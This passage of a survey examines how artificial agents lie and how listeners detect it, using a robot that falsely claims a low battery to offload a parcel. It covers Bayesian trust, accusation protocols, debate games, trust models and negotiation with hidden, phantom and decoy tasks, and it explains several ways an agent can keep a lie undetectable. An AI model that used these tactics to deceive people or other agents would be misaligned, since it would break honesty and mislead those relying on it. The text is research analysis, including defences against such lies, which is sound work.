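A speaker that understood the rule could exploit it by telling the truth, knowing that B would believe the opposite. Sarkadi and colleagues recognise this possibility, but it requires reasoning about how the listener responds to distrust, which their speaker cannot do.

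### Working out what a claim is worth

Bayes's rule offers a better way to handle distrust. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), a listener applies the rule to the message itself, by asking how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing in each possible situation:

P(situation | message) ∝ P(message | situation) × P(situation)

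The last term is the listener's attitude to the statement before hearing it. The term before it contains the attitude to the speaker.

Suppose B starts with a 0.3 probability that A's battery is low. B also thinks that A always reports a low battery when it has one, and says "low" falsely in a proportion *f* of the cases when it doesn't. When A says "low", the probability that it is telling the truth becomes

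0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*f*).

If B thinks that A makes the false claim 10 per cent of the time, its belief rises from 0.30 to 0.81. At 50 per cent it rises to 0.46, and at 100 per cent it stays at 0.30. The middle row of this table gives these figures, and the other rows give the results for different starting beliefs about the battery.

| B's belief before A speaks | A says "low" falsely 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 100% of the time |
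|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With the payoffs from the earlier graded-belief example, B takes the parcel only if its belief is above 0.6. In the top row, even a fairly trustworthy A cannot persuade B. In the bottom row, B would take the parcel without hearing anything, so the lie is unnecessary. B's attitude to A matters most in the middle row, where A succeeds if B thinks A makes the false claim less than about 29 per cent of the time.

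Distrust never pushes B's belief below where it started. If A says "low" whatever the state of its battery, the message gives B no information, and B keeps its earlier belief. B would move towards the opposite belief only if it thought A was more likely to say "low" with a full battery than with a low one. If A said "low" 80 per cent of the time when its battery was full and only 20 per cent of the time when it was low, for example, the message would reduce B's belief from 0.3 to about 0.1. But a robot that wants to get rid of parcels has no reason to hide a low battery.

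The same calculation shows why B should believe a cautious A that says its battery is fine. B thinks that A always reports a low battery when it has one, so A would say this only if its battery were fine. B's belief that the battery is low drops to zero, however often B thinks A falsely reports a low battery.

Barnett and colleagues note that a listener may also be unsure how biased a speaker is. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A is completely honest and a 20 per cent chance that it always says "low". When A says "low", B's belief in a low battery rises to 0.68 and B takes the parcel. But a liar was more likely than an honest robot to send this message, so B now puts the chance that A is honest at only 55 per cent. If A says "low" again the next day, and B has learned nothing more about A or its battery, B's belief in a low battery reaches only 0.49 and B leaves the parcel.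 B has come to trust A less without catching it in a lie, though catching it would reduce that trust further.

### When a weak reason backfires

A listener can move towards the opposite of what a speaker wants for a better reason than the one in Sarkadi and colleagues' model. In the weak evidence effect, a juror may become more inclined to think the defendant innocent when the prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence. The juror expects the prosecutor to present the best evidence available, so a weak case suggests that there is nothing better.

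Barnett and colleagues tested this explanation with the Stick Contest. Each contestant could see five sticks, between one and nine inches long, and could show one to a judge. One contestant won a reward if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other if the judge decided that they averaged less. The judge knew this. If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, it favours "longer" because it is above the midpoint. But if that contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the other four can be more than six inches, and the average is probably below five.

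Before acting as judges, the 723 participants who completed the task said which stick they thought a contestant would show from the set 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. About two thirds expected a contestant to show the most extreme stick. Weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the "longer" side, backfired with these people. Their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher ratings favoured the contestant. The others, who expected contestants to hold back their best stick, gave an average rating of 50.1, so weak evidence hardly moved them.

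This fits the idea that the effect depends on what the listener expects of the speaker, but doesn't prove it. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they put in. The best-fitting model included what each person expected the contestant to show, but it fitted the answers only slightly better than one in which evidence backfires whenever it falls below some minimum strength, whoever presents it.

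The contestants could not lie, since they had to show real sticks. The same reasoning applies to robots that can. Suppose A always asks for help and always gives one of two reasons, and B expects it to choose between them as follows:

| A's reason | If A's battery is nearly empty | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| "My battery is nearly empty" | 80% | 10% |
| "My battery is a bit low" | 20% | 90% |

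B again starts with a 0.3 probability that the battery is nearly empty. The strong claim raises this to 0.77, and the weak one lowers it to 0.09. B expects a robot with a full battery to usually exaggerate a little and seldom lie outright, so B takes a modest complaint as a sign that A has no real problem. If A knows this, it has a reason to tell the bigger lie.

This changes if B isn't sure that A has anything to gain. Barnett and colleagues mention that a speaker may then do better to avoid its strongest argument, to look impartial. For example, A might say that its battery is a bit low and let B suggest taking the parcel.

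### Authority and personal relations

Attitudes other than trust can also decide whether a listener gives way. In *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation*, Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997) describe agents that support their proposals with appeals, offers of reward and threats, all intended to change the other agent's state of mind. The agents also have roles, and when arguments conflict, the authority of the agents making them helps decide which prevails.

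A speaker with authority over the listener can succeed with a lie that the listener has reason to doubt. In the case where B saw A leave the charger, B's argument that A needs no help and A's argument about its battery attacked each other, and both remained undecided. If A outranked B, and B settled such conflicts by rank, A's argument would win and B would take the parcel despite what it had seen. A's lie would not need to be plausible. The same rule would protect B from the lies of a lower-ranked robot, because B's own argument would prevail.

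Personal relations entered the field even earlier, through a story-writing program called TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan developed in the 1970s. It made up stories about woodland animals by giving a character a goal and working out a plan to achieve it. The characters could deceive one another, as teaching material from Vanderbilt University (2019) points out. According to *Story Generator Algorithms*, the program represented relations of competition, dominance, familiarity, affection, trust, deceit and indebtedness between them.

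Many of the characters' plans required getting another character to do something. The blog Grand Text Auto (2008) lists four ways they could try: asking, connecting the action to a goal they thought the other character had, bargaining, and threatening. The second is closest to A's approach, since A connects the parcel to B's goal of helping the team.

Each method seems to depend on a different attitude in the listener. A bargain requires B to trust A to keep its side, and a threat requires B to believe that A can and will carry it out. B might take the parcel because it feels indebted to A for carrying one for it last week, whether or not it believes the story about the battery. If B were fond enough of A, asking might be enough, and A would not need to lie.

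## What happens when the listener questions the justification?

B can question A's story about the battery and see what A replies before deciding whether to believe it. Parsons and McBurney let a listener challenge any statement, and Sklar and colleagues gave their liar a stock of further falsehoods for answering such challenges. But a challenge of that kind is only a request for reasons. To accuse A of hiding something, B needs a view about what A knows as well as about the battery.

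### Lies, mistakes and jokes

Suppose B believes A's battery is fine (¬ψ) and A says it is nearly empty (ψ). What B can conclude depends on what it already believed about A.

| What B already believed about A | In symbols | What B can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A thinks its battery is low | Bel(B, Bel(A, ψ)) | A is mistaken |
| A thinks its battery is fine | Bel(B, Bel(A, ¬ψ)) | A is trying to deceive B |
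| A thinks its battery is fine, and thinks B is aware of this | Bel(B, Bel(A, Bel(B, Bel(A, ¬ψ)))) | A is joking, or hinting at something |
| Nothing | (none) | A is lying or mistaken, but B can't tell which |

The third row works because a deceiver has to think the deception might succeed. If A and B have just left the charger side by side, A can't expect B to believe that A's battery is low. B should look for another meaning in A's claim, such as a complaint about how slow the charger is.

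If B catches A in a lie, it also learns something about A's aims. It knows that A wanted it to believe the battery was low, and can probably infer that A wants to get rid of the parcel.

Usually, though, the last row applies to B, because B has no particular beliefs about what A thinks of its own battery. Van Ditmarsch's sceptical listener always assumes a mistake. B could instead tell A what it suspects and judge A by the answer.

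### A protocol for accusations

Takahashi and Yokohama give each agent two argumentation frameworks, its own and a prediction of the other agent's. The agents take turns, and each turn is one of three moves:

- *Assert*: put forward an argument. After the opening claim, it must attack something the other agent has said.
- *Suspect*: accuse the other agent of making an argument while hiding a counterargument to it. The accuser must predict that the other agent knows the counterargument and does not reject it.
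- *Excuse*: answer an accusation by attacking the counterargument. The accused agent must do this on its very next turn.

An agent that can either assert or suspect should suspect, so that no suspicious argument goes unquestioned. Whenever an agent makes an argument, the listener adds it to its own framework, and both agents add it to their predictions.

Two definitions distinguish being dishonest from looking dishonest. Both use the grounded labelling, the cautious procedure described earlier for deciding which arguments to accept.

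- An argument is *dishonest* if its label in the speaker's own framework is not *in*.
- An argument is *suspicious* if its label in the listener's prediction of the speaker's framework is not *in*.

The definitions refer to different frameworks, so an argument can meet either definition without meeting the other. The table shows this for A's claim that its battery is nearly empty.

| | B has no reason to think A has charged | B saw A at the charger, and predicts that A remembers |
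|---|---|---|
| A's battery is low | A has been out since dawn: neither dishonest nor suspicious | The charger had no power: suspicious but not dishonest |
| A's battery is full | A charged while B was away: dishonest but not suspicious | A charged in front of B: dishonest and suspicious |

A false but plausible justification usually belongs in the bottom left cell, where the protocol doesn't help B because B has nothing to accuse A of. The protocol helps when B knows a little more than A thinks B does.

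### Alice, Bob and Charlie's laboratory

In Takahashi and Yokohama's example, Alice wants Bob to apply with her to Professor Charlie's research laboratory. Alice likes strict professors. Bob wants a generous one who isn't strict, and Alice knows it. She opens by saying that they should apply because Charlie is generous. Bob accuses her of hiding that Charlie is strict.

Alice has two possible excuses if she meets the objection that Charlie is strict. She can say that he isn't, since he gave her an excellent grade for a report that wasn't very good, or she can admit that he is but say that he can help Bob with his promotion. She rejects the excuse about the grade herself, because she has heard that some students failed, but she accepts the one about promotion. Her opening claim is honest by the definition because she has a good answer to the objection.

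The dialogue can continue in three ways:

- **A dishonest excuse exposed.** Alice uses the excuse about her grade. Bob replies that some students failed and that she is hiding this too. Alice has no answer, so she counts as dishonest. She can't fall back on the promotion, because an excuse has to answer the latest accusation.
- **An honest excuse accepted.** Alice uses the excuse about promotion. Bob predicts nothing in her framework that would defeat it, so he stops suspecting her.
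- **A dishonest excuse accepted.** Alice uses the excuse about her grade, and Bob again brings up the students who failed. She says that this is only a rumour, and that she read on the noticeboard that everyone passed. She knows a counterargument to this as well, but Bob doesn't know that she does.

The labels in Bob's prediction of Alice's framework at the end of each dialogue are as follows.

| Argument | Dishonest excuse exposed | Honest excuse accepted | Dishonest excuse accepted |
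|---|---|---|---|
| Apply, because Charlie is generous | out | in | in |
| Charlie is strict | in | out | out |
| He gave Alice a good grade | out | (absent) | in |
| He can help with promotion | (absent) | in | (absent) |
| Some students failed | in | in | out |
| The noticeboard shows that all passed | (absent) | (absent) | in |

In the last column, the lie about the noticeboard defeats the rumour, which restores the good grade. The good grade then defeats the claim that Charlie is strict, which restores Alice's opening claim. In the first column, Alice begins with an honest argument that she could have defended honestly, and she fails only because she chose the wrong excuse.

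Clearing up Bob's suspicions may not persuade him, because his own framework may contain objections that he doesn't expect Alice to know about, and he can still assert those. Alice succeeds if her opening claim is *in* within Bob's own framework once neither of them has anything left to assert or suspect.

Takahashi and Yokohama also give a condition under which a speaker can always clear a suspicious argument. The arguments form a tree, with the opening claim at the top, the objections to it below, the replies to those objections below them, and so on. The speaker chooses one reply to each objection. It can clear the argument if it has a reply to every objection that the listener's prediction would leave unanswered. These include objections that become relevant only after the speaker replies, as the failed students did when Alice mentioned her grade.

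Robot A's replies to objections don't have to be honest. If robot B says "you were at the charger at nine", A could reply that the charger had no power. If B says "another robot charged there at ten", A could reply that someone must have fixed it. As long as A has another reply ready for each objection, B can't show that A is lying.

### When an honest speaker has no answer

An agent that can't excuse itself counts as dishonest even if it has been honest. Suppose A truthfully says that its battery is nearly empty, and B replies, "You know there's a free charger round the corner, and you're not telling me." A didn't know about the charger, so it has no answer, and the dialogue ends with A wrongly judged a deceiver.

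Takahashi and Yokohama prove that this can't happen under one of their assumptions, which is that the listener's prediction contains only arguments that the speaker really has. The proof is short:

1. An honest speaker's argument is *in* in its own framework, so every counterargument there is *out*.
2. By assumption, the counterargument that the listener brings up is one of these.
3. A counterargument is *out* only if something that is *in* attacks it.
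4. The speaker can offer that as an honest excuse.

The free charger violates the assumption at step 2. Step 4 also has a gap. The protocol forbids any excuse that is part of a circle of attacks, and an honest speaker might have no other excuse. The result is guaranteed only if the attacks don't form a circle.

The assumption about predictions is hard to defend for real agents. B's prediction can be incomplete, but it must never include an argument that A doesn't have. Since A's framework is private, B can't check this. Takahashi and Yokohama say someone should investigate what happens without the assumption.

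### Simulating dishonest dialogues

A program can test far more than three dialogues. In *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, Kokusho and Takahashi (2018) implemented the protocol and added a fourth move, passing, which lets an agent stay silent. They used trees of fewer than 20 arguments, each with at most three direct counterarguments. This is about the size of real discussions of a social issue that they had observed in a laboratory.

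In every case, either the speaker or the listener knew the whole tree, and the other knew about half of it. One of the two also started with a prediction of the other's framework, while the other had none. For each of the four resulting combinations, Kokusho and Takahashi tested 50 cases, with ten starting positions on each of five trees, and ran every possible dialogue. They called the speaker dominant in a case if it won at least as many dialogues as it lost. A speaker wins by persuading the listener or exposing it as dishonest.

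The last four columns give the percentage of cases in which the speaker was dominant. A "dishonest" agent here is one that may use dishonest arguments as well as honest ones.

| Knows the whole tree | Has a prediction | Both dishonest | Only listener dishonest | Only speaker dishonest | Both dishonest, passing only as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | 36 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
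| Listener | Listener | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Speaker | Listener | 62 | 60 | 62 | 50 |
| Listener | Speaker | 40 | 40 | 40 | 64 |

Dishonesty made very little difference. When the listener could be dishonest, letting the speaker be dishonest too made the speaker dominant in three more of the 200 cases, two in the first row and one in the third. It never made the speaker lose dominance. Kokusho and Takahashi write in their summary that dishonesty affects the chance of success, but in their discussion they report no significant effect. Restricting passes changed the figures more, though in opposite directions in the last two rows, and Kokusho and Takahashi didn't consider that difference significant either. They report no statistical tests.

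The researchers hoped to find a general relationship between what the agents know and predict at the start and who wins, but they found none and left the question open. They expected a speaker with a prediction of the listener to do better, but it did worse, with 36 per cent in the first row against 62 per cent in the third. They attributed this to differences in the shape of the listener's framework. The rows also differ in whether the listener can predict the speaker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker's prediction.

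These results are weak evidence about how a skilful liar would do, because every possible dialogue counts equally, including those in which the speaker picks a hopeless excuse, as Alice did with her grade. A speaker that used its prediction to choose its lies might do much better.

Dishonesty did help the speaker in two cases from the first row, where an honest speaker lost every dialogue but a dishonest one sometimes won by exposing the listener's dishonesty. In one of these cases, the dishonest speaker won 22 dialogues this way, or 2 per cent of the total. Its extra arguments drew more replies from the listener, including dishonest ones that the listener couldn't excuse.

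Kokusho and Takahashi also noticed that an agent can often make the same argument as either an assertion or an accusation. Accusing is better, because the other agent loses if it can't answer at once. An agent that starts with no prediction can still make accusations later, since it builds a prediction from what the two agents say. The rules don't penalize the accuser for a wrong accusation, which leaves an honest speaker without an excuse worse off.

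### Winning a debate

The simulated speakers had to change the listener's mind, but in other settings, such as a public debate, a speaker may only need to leave its opponent unable to reply. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) describes a game in which two players argue and either may use false or inaccurate arguments to win.

Sakama (2013), in *Debate Games in Logic Programming*, gives a courtroom example in which each player has a set of rules and facts, and adds to it whatever the other player says:

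1. The prosecutor says that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive.
2. The defence says that he is not guilty because there is no evidence.
3. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness.
4. The defence says that the witness is not credible because it was dark.

An honest prosecutor has no reply and loses. A dishonest one can say that it wasn't dark, because there was a light in the victim's apartment. The prosecutor knows that the light was broken, but the defence doesn't.

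Sakama grades claims by how they relate to what the player believes.

| Grade | What the player believes |
|---|---|
| Credible | The conclusion, for the reason given |
| Misleading | The conclusion, but not for the reason given |
| Incredible | That the conclusion holds on one consistent view of the facts but not on another |
| Incorrect | Not the conclusion, but nothing that rules it out |
| False | Something that contradicts the conclusion |

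The prosecutor's claim is incorrect rather than false, because a broken light doesn't prove that it was dark. Robot A's claim about its battery is false. Sakama recommends that players choose credible claims first, then incredible, incorrect and false ones, in that order. Misleading claims don't help a player win, because a player who believes the conclusion can always argue for it honestly.

Sakama proves that an honest player wins if it knows everything its opponent knows and something more, and concludes that such a player has no reason to be dishonest. That conclusion holds if the player wants to defend something it believes. But Robot A wants to defend something it doesn't believe, and no amount of knowledge would give it an honest argument for that. The result is more useful to B, which could beat any lie honestly if it knew everything A knew and more, but then A's justification would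 not have been plausible.

Staying silent also puts the listener at a disadvantage in a debate. When Kokusho and Takahashi ran their dialogues as debates, they judged the winner only by what the agents had said. In the first of their four combinations, letting the listener pass at any time raised the speaker's share of dominant cases from 34 to 68 per cent, because an opening claim stands if nobody attacks it.

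### Contradictions and known facts

Sakama's players have no predictions about each other, so they have to detect dishonesty from what the other player says. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) describes Sakama's test as a search for self-contradiction. A player has been deceptive if it has presented two arguments as acceptable and they are connected by a chain of its own arguments with an odd number of attacks. In the simplest case, one of the two arguments attacks the other.

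Arisaka and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example from the party game Mafia. Three players remain: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only his own. They are arguing about whom to hang.

1. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer.
2. The detective reveals his role and accuses the real killer.
3. The killer says that *he* is the detective and that the other man is the killer.

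If the civilian changes his mind and accuses the real killer, the test flags him because his two guesses conflict, even though he has been honest throughout. It misses the killer because his two claims are consistent. The detective knows that both claims are lies, but the killer is unlikely to admit it. Robot A would also escape detection by keeping its claims consistent.

Arisaka and colleagues instead have the detective compare two things: what the killer claims in public, and what the detective thinks the killer believes. Facts that the detective knows the killer knows take priority over other arguments. The detective works out which arguments are acceptable in each case, and then looks only at the ones the killer has just announced. There are three possible verdicts:

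- *Dishonest*, if no acceptable combination of these arguments in public matches any in the killer's own view, as the detective pictures it.
- *Honest*, if the combinations match exactly and the detective knows that all the announced arguments are facts.
- *Undecided*, in all other cases.

The killer publicly accepts both "I am the detective" and "he is the killer". The detective believes the killer accepts neither, so the verdict is "dishonest".

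Giving facts priority also guards against a liar that pretends to have changed its mind. Suppose A says that its battery is nearly empty, and later has to admit that it charged at nine. A could claim that its gauge and the charger's log had conflicted all along, and that it had reasonably believed the gauge but now believes the log. A would then look just like the civilian. If B knows that A never doubted the log, B can reject the supposed conflict.

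The undecided verdict lets B avoid condemning A just because B can't confirm what A says. But B gives the same verdict to a true claim it can't check and to a false but plausible one.

### Trust after exposure

Detecting dishonesty can also affect later conversations. In Arisaka and colleagues' model, each agent rates its trust in every other agent with a whole number. Judging an agent honest can't lower that number, judging it dishonest can't raise it, and an undecided verdict leaves it unchanged. The model doesn't specify how far the number moves, if it moves at all. Trust plays no part in detecting dishonesty, but it settles conflicts. If the civilian can't tell which of the other two players is lying, he sides with the one he trusts more.

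This gives the killer a reason to be vague. He could reply that the other man might be bluffing, rather than claim to be the detective himself. The killer doesn't know whether there is a detective in the game, so even the real detective can't show that the reply is dishonest, and the killer keeps his reputation for the next game. Robot A could similarly say that its battery might not last.

Ogunniye, Toniolo and Oren, in *A Dynamic Model of Trust in Dialogues*, follow trust over repeated exchanges. In this dialogue game, designed at the universities of Aberdeen and St Andrews, each round deals with one claim. At the end of a round, each participant ranks the others again. A participant loses trust for any of three reasons:

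- It contradicts itself.
- It can't justify an argument, because someone else's argument defeats it.
- It retracts an argument after someone has attacked it.

Each participant decides which of these matters most. The ranking also affects which arguments win, because an attack on a more trusted participant's argument counts against the attacker.

The example is a discussion of the death penalty among three participants, Agi, Agj and Agk, described from Agk's point of view. In the first round, Agi says that the death penalty is legitimate, and Agj objects that God does not want us to kill. Agk replies that God does not exist, and Agi points out that some people believe in God. This undermines Agi's own position, because it defends Agj's objection. Agk also defeats Agj's objection directly, by saying that the law should not depend on what some people believe. So Agi has contradicted itself,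 and Agj has failed to justify its argument. Agk considers Agj's fault worse and ranks Agi above Agj.

In the second round, both agents have an argument that someone defeats, but Agj also has one that survives, so Agk now ranks Agj higher. The new ranking does not depend on what happened in the first round.

We can put the robots through the same game by adding a third robot, C. At the start, B trusts A and C equally.

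| Round | What happens | What B concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A falsely says that its battery is nearly empty. Nobody objects. | A has done nothing wrong |
| 2 | A says it again, also falsely. C says that it saw A at the charger, and A has no reply. | A can't justify its claim, so B ranks C above A |
| 3 | A's battery really is nearly empty. C again says that it saw A at the charger. A truthfully replies that the charger had no power. | A's reply fails because B trusts C more, so A again can't justify its claim |

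In round 1, A loses no trust because none of the three rules covers lying. A plausible lie is consistent, nobody defeats it, and A need not retract it. In round 3, A is honest and has a good answer, but it fails because B no longer trusts both robots equally. Ogunniye and colleagues describe this kind of feedback, in which low trust makes an argument harder to justify and so lowers trust further.

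A could have withdrawn its claim in round 2, but retracting an argument also counts against A. A does better to withdraw the lie as soon as C speaks up if B penalizes a retraction less than an unjustified claim, and to maintain the lie if B penalizes a retraction more.

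## When does a false justification pay in negotiation?

In a negotiation, robot B can ask for something in return for taking robot A's parcel. Whether a lie helps the liar then depends on the deal the two would have reached without it. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) studied agents that rearrange blocks without knowing each other's goals, and found that lying sometimes helps the liar. They looked separately at cooperative encounters, where each agent is better off for having the other around; compromises, where each would rather be alone but can still gain from a deal; and conflicts, where no deal suits both.

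In a compromise, an agent can gain by understating how much it values its goal. Suppose two robots, A and B, can reach their goals only through a joint plan in which one part takes 6 units of work and the other takes 2. A would do up to 6 units to reach its goal and B up to 3, so together they would accept 9 units of work for a plan that takes 8. If they assign the parts by a lottery that splits the gain equally, A does the larger part with probability 7/8 and each gains 0.5 on average. If A claims that it would do only 5.5 units, the gain to be shared appears to fall from 1 to 0.5, and each seems to get 0.25. The lottery then gives A an average of 5.25 units of work, so A really gains 0.75. The lie fails if A claims 5 or less, because the plan then appears to leave no gain to share.

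### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Deliveries are simpler, because agents never interfere with each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe two postmen who can swap letters before they set out and must return to the post office at the end. A postman's gain from a deal is the length of his original round minus the length of his new one. If the two don't agree, each does his original round and gains nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the postmen choose the deal with the highest product of the two gains, pick at random if several deals tie, and always carry out the deal.

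An agent can lie about its tasks in three ways:

- It can *hide* a task that it has.
- It can claim a *phantom* task, which doesn't exist and which it couldn't produce.
- It can claim a *decoy* task, which doesn't exist but which it could produce if asked, for example by quickly writing a letter.

These lies work as justifications because "I have to go that way anyway" is a reason for B to accept a particular division of the work.

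Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples carry over to the robots. A and B each have one parcel for a near bay, 1 unit from the depot, and one for a far bay, 2 units away in another direction. Alone, each would travel 6 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes to which bay. The robot that goes to the near bay travels 2 units and gains 4, and the other travels 4 and gains 2.

| What A declares | The deal | A's real gain | B's gain |
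|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | A coin decides who goes where | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Only the far parcel (hiding the near one) | A goes to the near bay, B to the far bay | 4 | 2 |
| Both parcels, and a phantom for a bay 3 units beyond the near one | A goes to the near bay and beyond, B to the far bay | 4 | 2 |

When A hides its near parcel, it seems to have a round of only 4, so it would gain nothing by going to the far bay. The deal sends it to the near bay, where it also drops off the hidden parcel. When A instead invents a phantom delivery, B would have to travel 8 to make it, which is more than B's whole round, so A has to make that trip. The near bay is on the way, and A turns round there without B having any way to find out.

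### Letting a lottery decide

Both lies work because there are only a few ways to divide two bays. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore also consider all-or-nothing deals, in which a lottery decides which agent does all the work. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of the rounds that A and B declare, and *c* the cost of doing everything they declare. Both agents seem to gain equally if A does all the work with probability

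(*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2*c*.

If both robots are honest, *a*, *b* and *c* are all 6, so A's chance of doing all the work is 1/2 and its average gain is still 3. If A hides the near parcel, *a* falls to 4 and A's chance falls to 1/3. But whenever B does the work, A has to deliver the hidden parcel itself, which reduces its gain by 2, so its average gain drops to 2.67. Inventing a phantom parcel is worse for A, because it raises both *a* and *c* to 12 and A's chance to 3/4. A's average gain falls to 1.5, and in the one case in four where B has to do all the work, B asks for a parcel that doesn't exist.

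A decoy can still benefit the agent that uses it. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, the post office and six addresses form a ring of seven streets, each 1 unit long. Agent A has letters for four neighbouring addresses, and agent B has letters for the other two. A shortcut through the middle of the ring lets A finish its own round in 6 units. A falsely claims to have a letter for a house on the shortcut.

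| | Both honest | A adds the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| A's declared round (*a*) | 6 | 6 |
| B's declared round (*b*) | 4 | 4 |
| All declared letters (*c*) | 7 | 9 |
| Chance that A does everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| A's real gain | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| B's gain | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The lottery is more likely to assign all the work to the agent with the longer round. A's chance of having to do it exceeds one half by (*a* − *b*)/2*c*, and the decoy reduces this excess because it raises *c* but not *a*. If A has to do everything, it ignores the decoy and travels 7. If B has to, A writes the decoy letter and B travels 9. On average, the decoy adds 1 unit to B's travel but saves A only 0.22, because the other 0.78 is B's unnecessary detour to deliver the letter.

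A needs to know very little about B to do this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent that knows only that its own round is longer than the other's can find a decoy that may help it and can't hurt it, by picking an address it would pass anyway. A doesn't need to know where B is going, whereas the liars in earlier sections needed a model of what the listener believed.

### Which lies can pay

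Whether a lie can pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three increasingly strict conditions:

- Costs are *subadditive* if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. This holds for the postmen on any map.
- Costs are *concave* if an extra task never adds more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. This holds for the postmen if the map has no loops. The decoy example breaks the condition, because the house on the shortcut adds nothing to A's round but 2 to the combined one.
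- Costs are *modular* if the only saving comes from tasks that the two sets share. Sending faxes is an example, if each number costs a fixed amount to dial however many pages follow.

The table shows which lies can benefit the liar under each condition. The middle column covers deals in which the agents divide the tasks into any two lots and a lottery decides which agent gets which lot.

| Costs | Fixed division | Lottery over two lots | All-or-nothing lottery |
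|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy | Decoy |
| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

An entry means that the lie benefits the agent telling it in at least one situation, not that it usually does. The two lotteries in the subadditive row stop phantoms only if agents are penalized enough when they can't produce a task they claimed.

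These results don't cover A's claim that its battery is nearly empty, which implies that the same parcel would take A more effort than it would take B. They assume that any given set of tasks takes every agent the same effort, so an agent can lie about which tasks it has but not about how hard they are for it.

### Threats, promises and appeals

The postmen exchange lists of tasks, but negotiators usually also argue. In 1998, Sarit Kraus, Katia Sycara and Amir Evenchik described agents that use six kinds of argument to change each other's intentions, trying the milder kinds first and threats last. A could use any of the six kinds dishonestly.

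| Argument | What A might say | What could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to common practice | "Other robots take parcels like this, and it works out well for them." | They don't, or it doesn't |
| Appeal to precedent | "You took one from C in the same situation." | B didn't, or the situation was different |
| Appeal to a past promise | "You said you would help me today." | B said no such thing |
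| Appeal to self-interest | "This will take you past the charger." | It won't |
| Promise of a reward | "I'll carry two of yours tomorrow." | A doesn't intend to |
| Threat | "Refuse, and I'll stop carrying yours." | A doesn't intend to, or can't |

Robot B remembers its own promises and actions, so false claims about them are seldom plausible. Robot A can lie more plausibly about what other robots do or what is on a route that B hasn't taken.

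B can't yet call a promise or a threat untrue, but either can be insincere. An empty threat that works is easier on A than an insincere promise that works, because A never has to carry out the threat, while the promise has to be kept the next day. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen always keep to their deals, so none of this arises for them.

A could also lie about what it wants. If A wants the early slot at the charger and B wants the late one, both can have their choice. But if A finds this out before B does, it can pretend to want the late slot, give it up as a concession, and ask B to take the parcel in return.

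### What a free message can convey

A loses nothing by saying that its battery is low, whether or not that is true, and B can't check. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much these messages can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

Suppose A's need for help is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. B wants to take over exactly that share of A's load, and A always wants B to take over a small amount *d* more. Each robot's loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what happens. B can't rely on exact reports, because if it believed them, A would always add *d*.

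A can be credible if its reports are vaguer. If *d* is 0.1, A can credibly tell B whether its need is below or above 0.3. B takes on 0.15 of the load in the first case and 0.65 in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. If A's need is exactly 0.3, it would like B to take on 0.4, which is equally far from both. A prefers the smaller share if its need is lower than that and the larger share if its need is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If *d* is 0.01, A can choose between up to seven different reports. If *d* is 0.25 or more, B learns nothing from A's report and should take on half the load whatever A says. In general, the number of different reports can't exceed the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*d* is less than 1.

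In the running example, A wants B to take the parcel whatever the state of the battery, so the lie can help A only if B is unsure what A wants, or thinks A may be honest even when lying would help A.

Lists of tasks are different because a false entry can harm the agent that makes it. When agent A declared a parcel that did not exist, the all-or-nothing deal gave A three quarters of the work.

### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

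Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson looked for similar rules for arguments. In their set-up, agents submit arguments to a judge, who decides which to accept using the grounded labelling, the cautious procedure from earlier sections. In the first version, from 2008, agents can withhold arguments but not invent any, and each wants the judge to accept as many of its own arguments as possible. Honesty is then the best strategy if no agent has an argument that attacks another of that agent's arguments, directly or through a longer chain with an odd number of attacks.

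A year later, with Fernando Tohmé, they considered agents that can also invent arguments and that each care about only one. Honesty is the best strategy if two conditions hold for every agent:

1. None of its own arguments attacks the one it cares about, directly or indirectly.
2. No argument that it *doesn't* have would defend the one it cares about, directly or indirectly.

Robot A breaks both. It cares about the argument that B should take A's parcel. A knows that it could finish the delivery itself, which attacks that argument, so A does better to keep quiet about this if B doesn't know. A doesn't have the argument "my battery is nearly empty", but that argument would defend the one it cares about.

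The second condition in effect requires that no useful lie exists, and a judge can't meet it just by asking for honesty. The warehouse's designer could get closer by having the judge ignore any battery claim that lacks a reading from the charger. A robot with a full battery could then no longer use the argument.

### Behaviour that no known opponent would produce

Even if B has no say in the rules, it can watch what A does over time. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for a listener whose opponent reasons more deeply than it does. The listener can't work out the opponent's intentions, because its opponent model doesn't include agents that model the listener. But it can notice that the opponent isn't behaving like any agent it knows.

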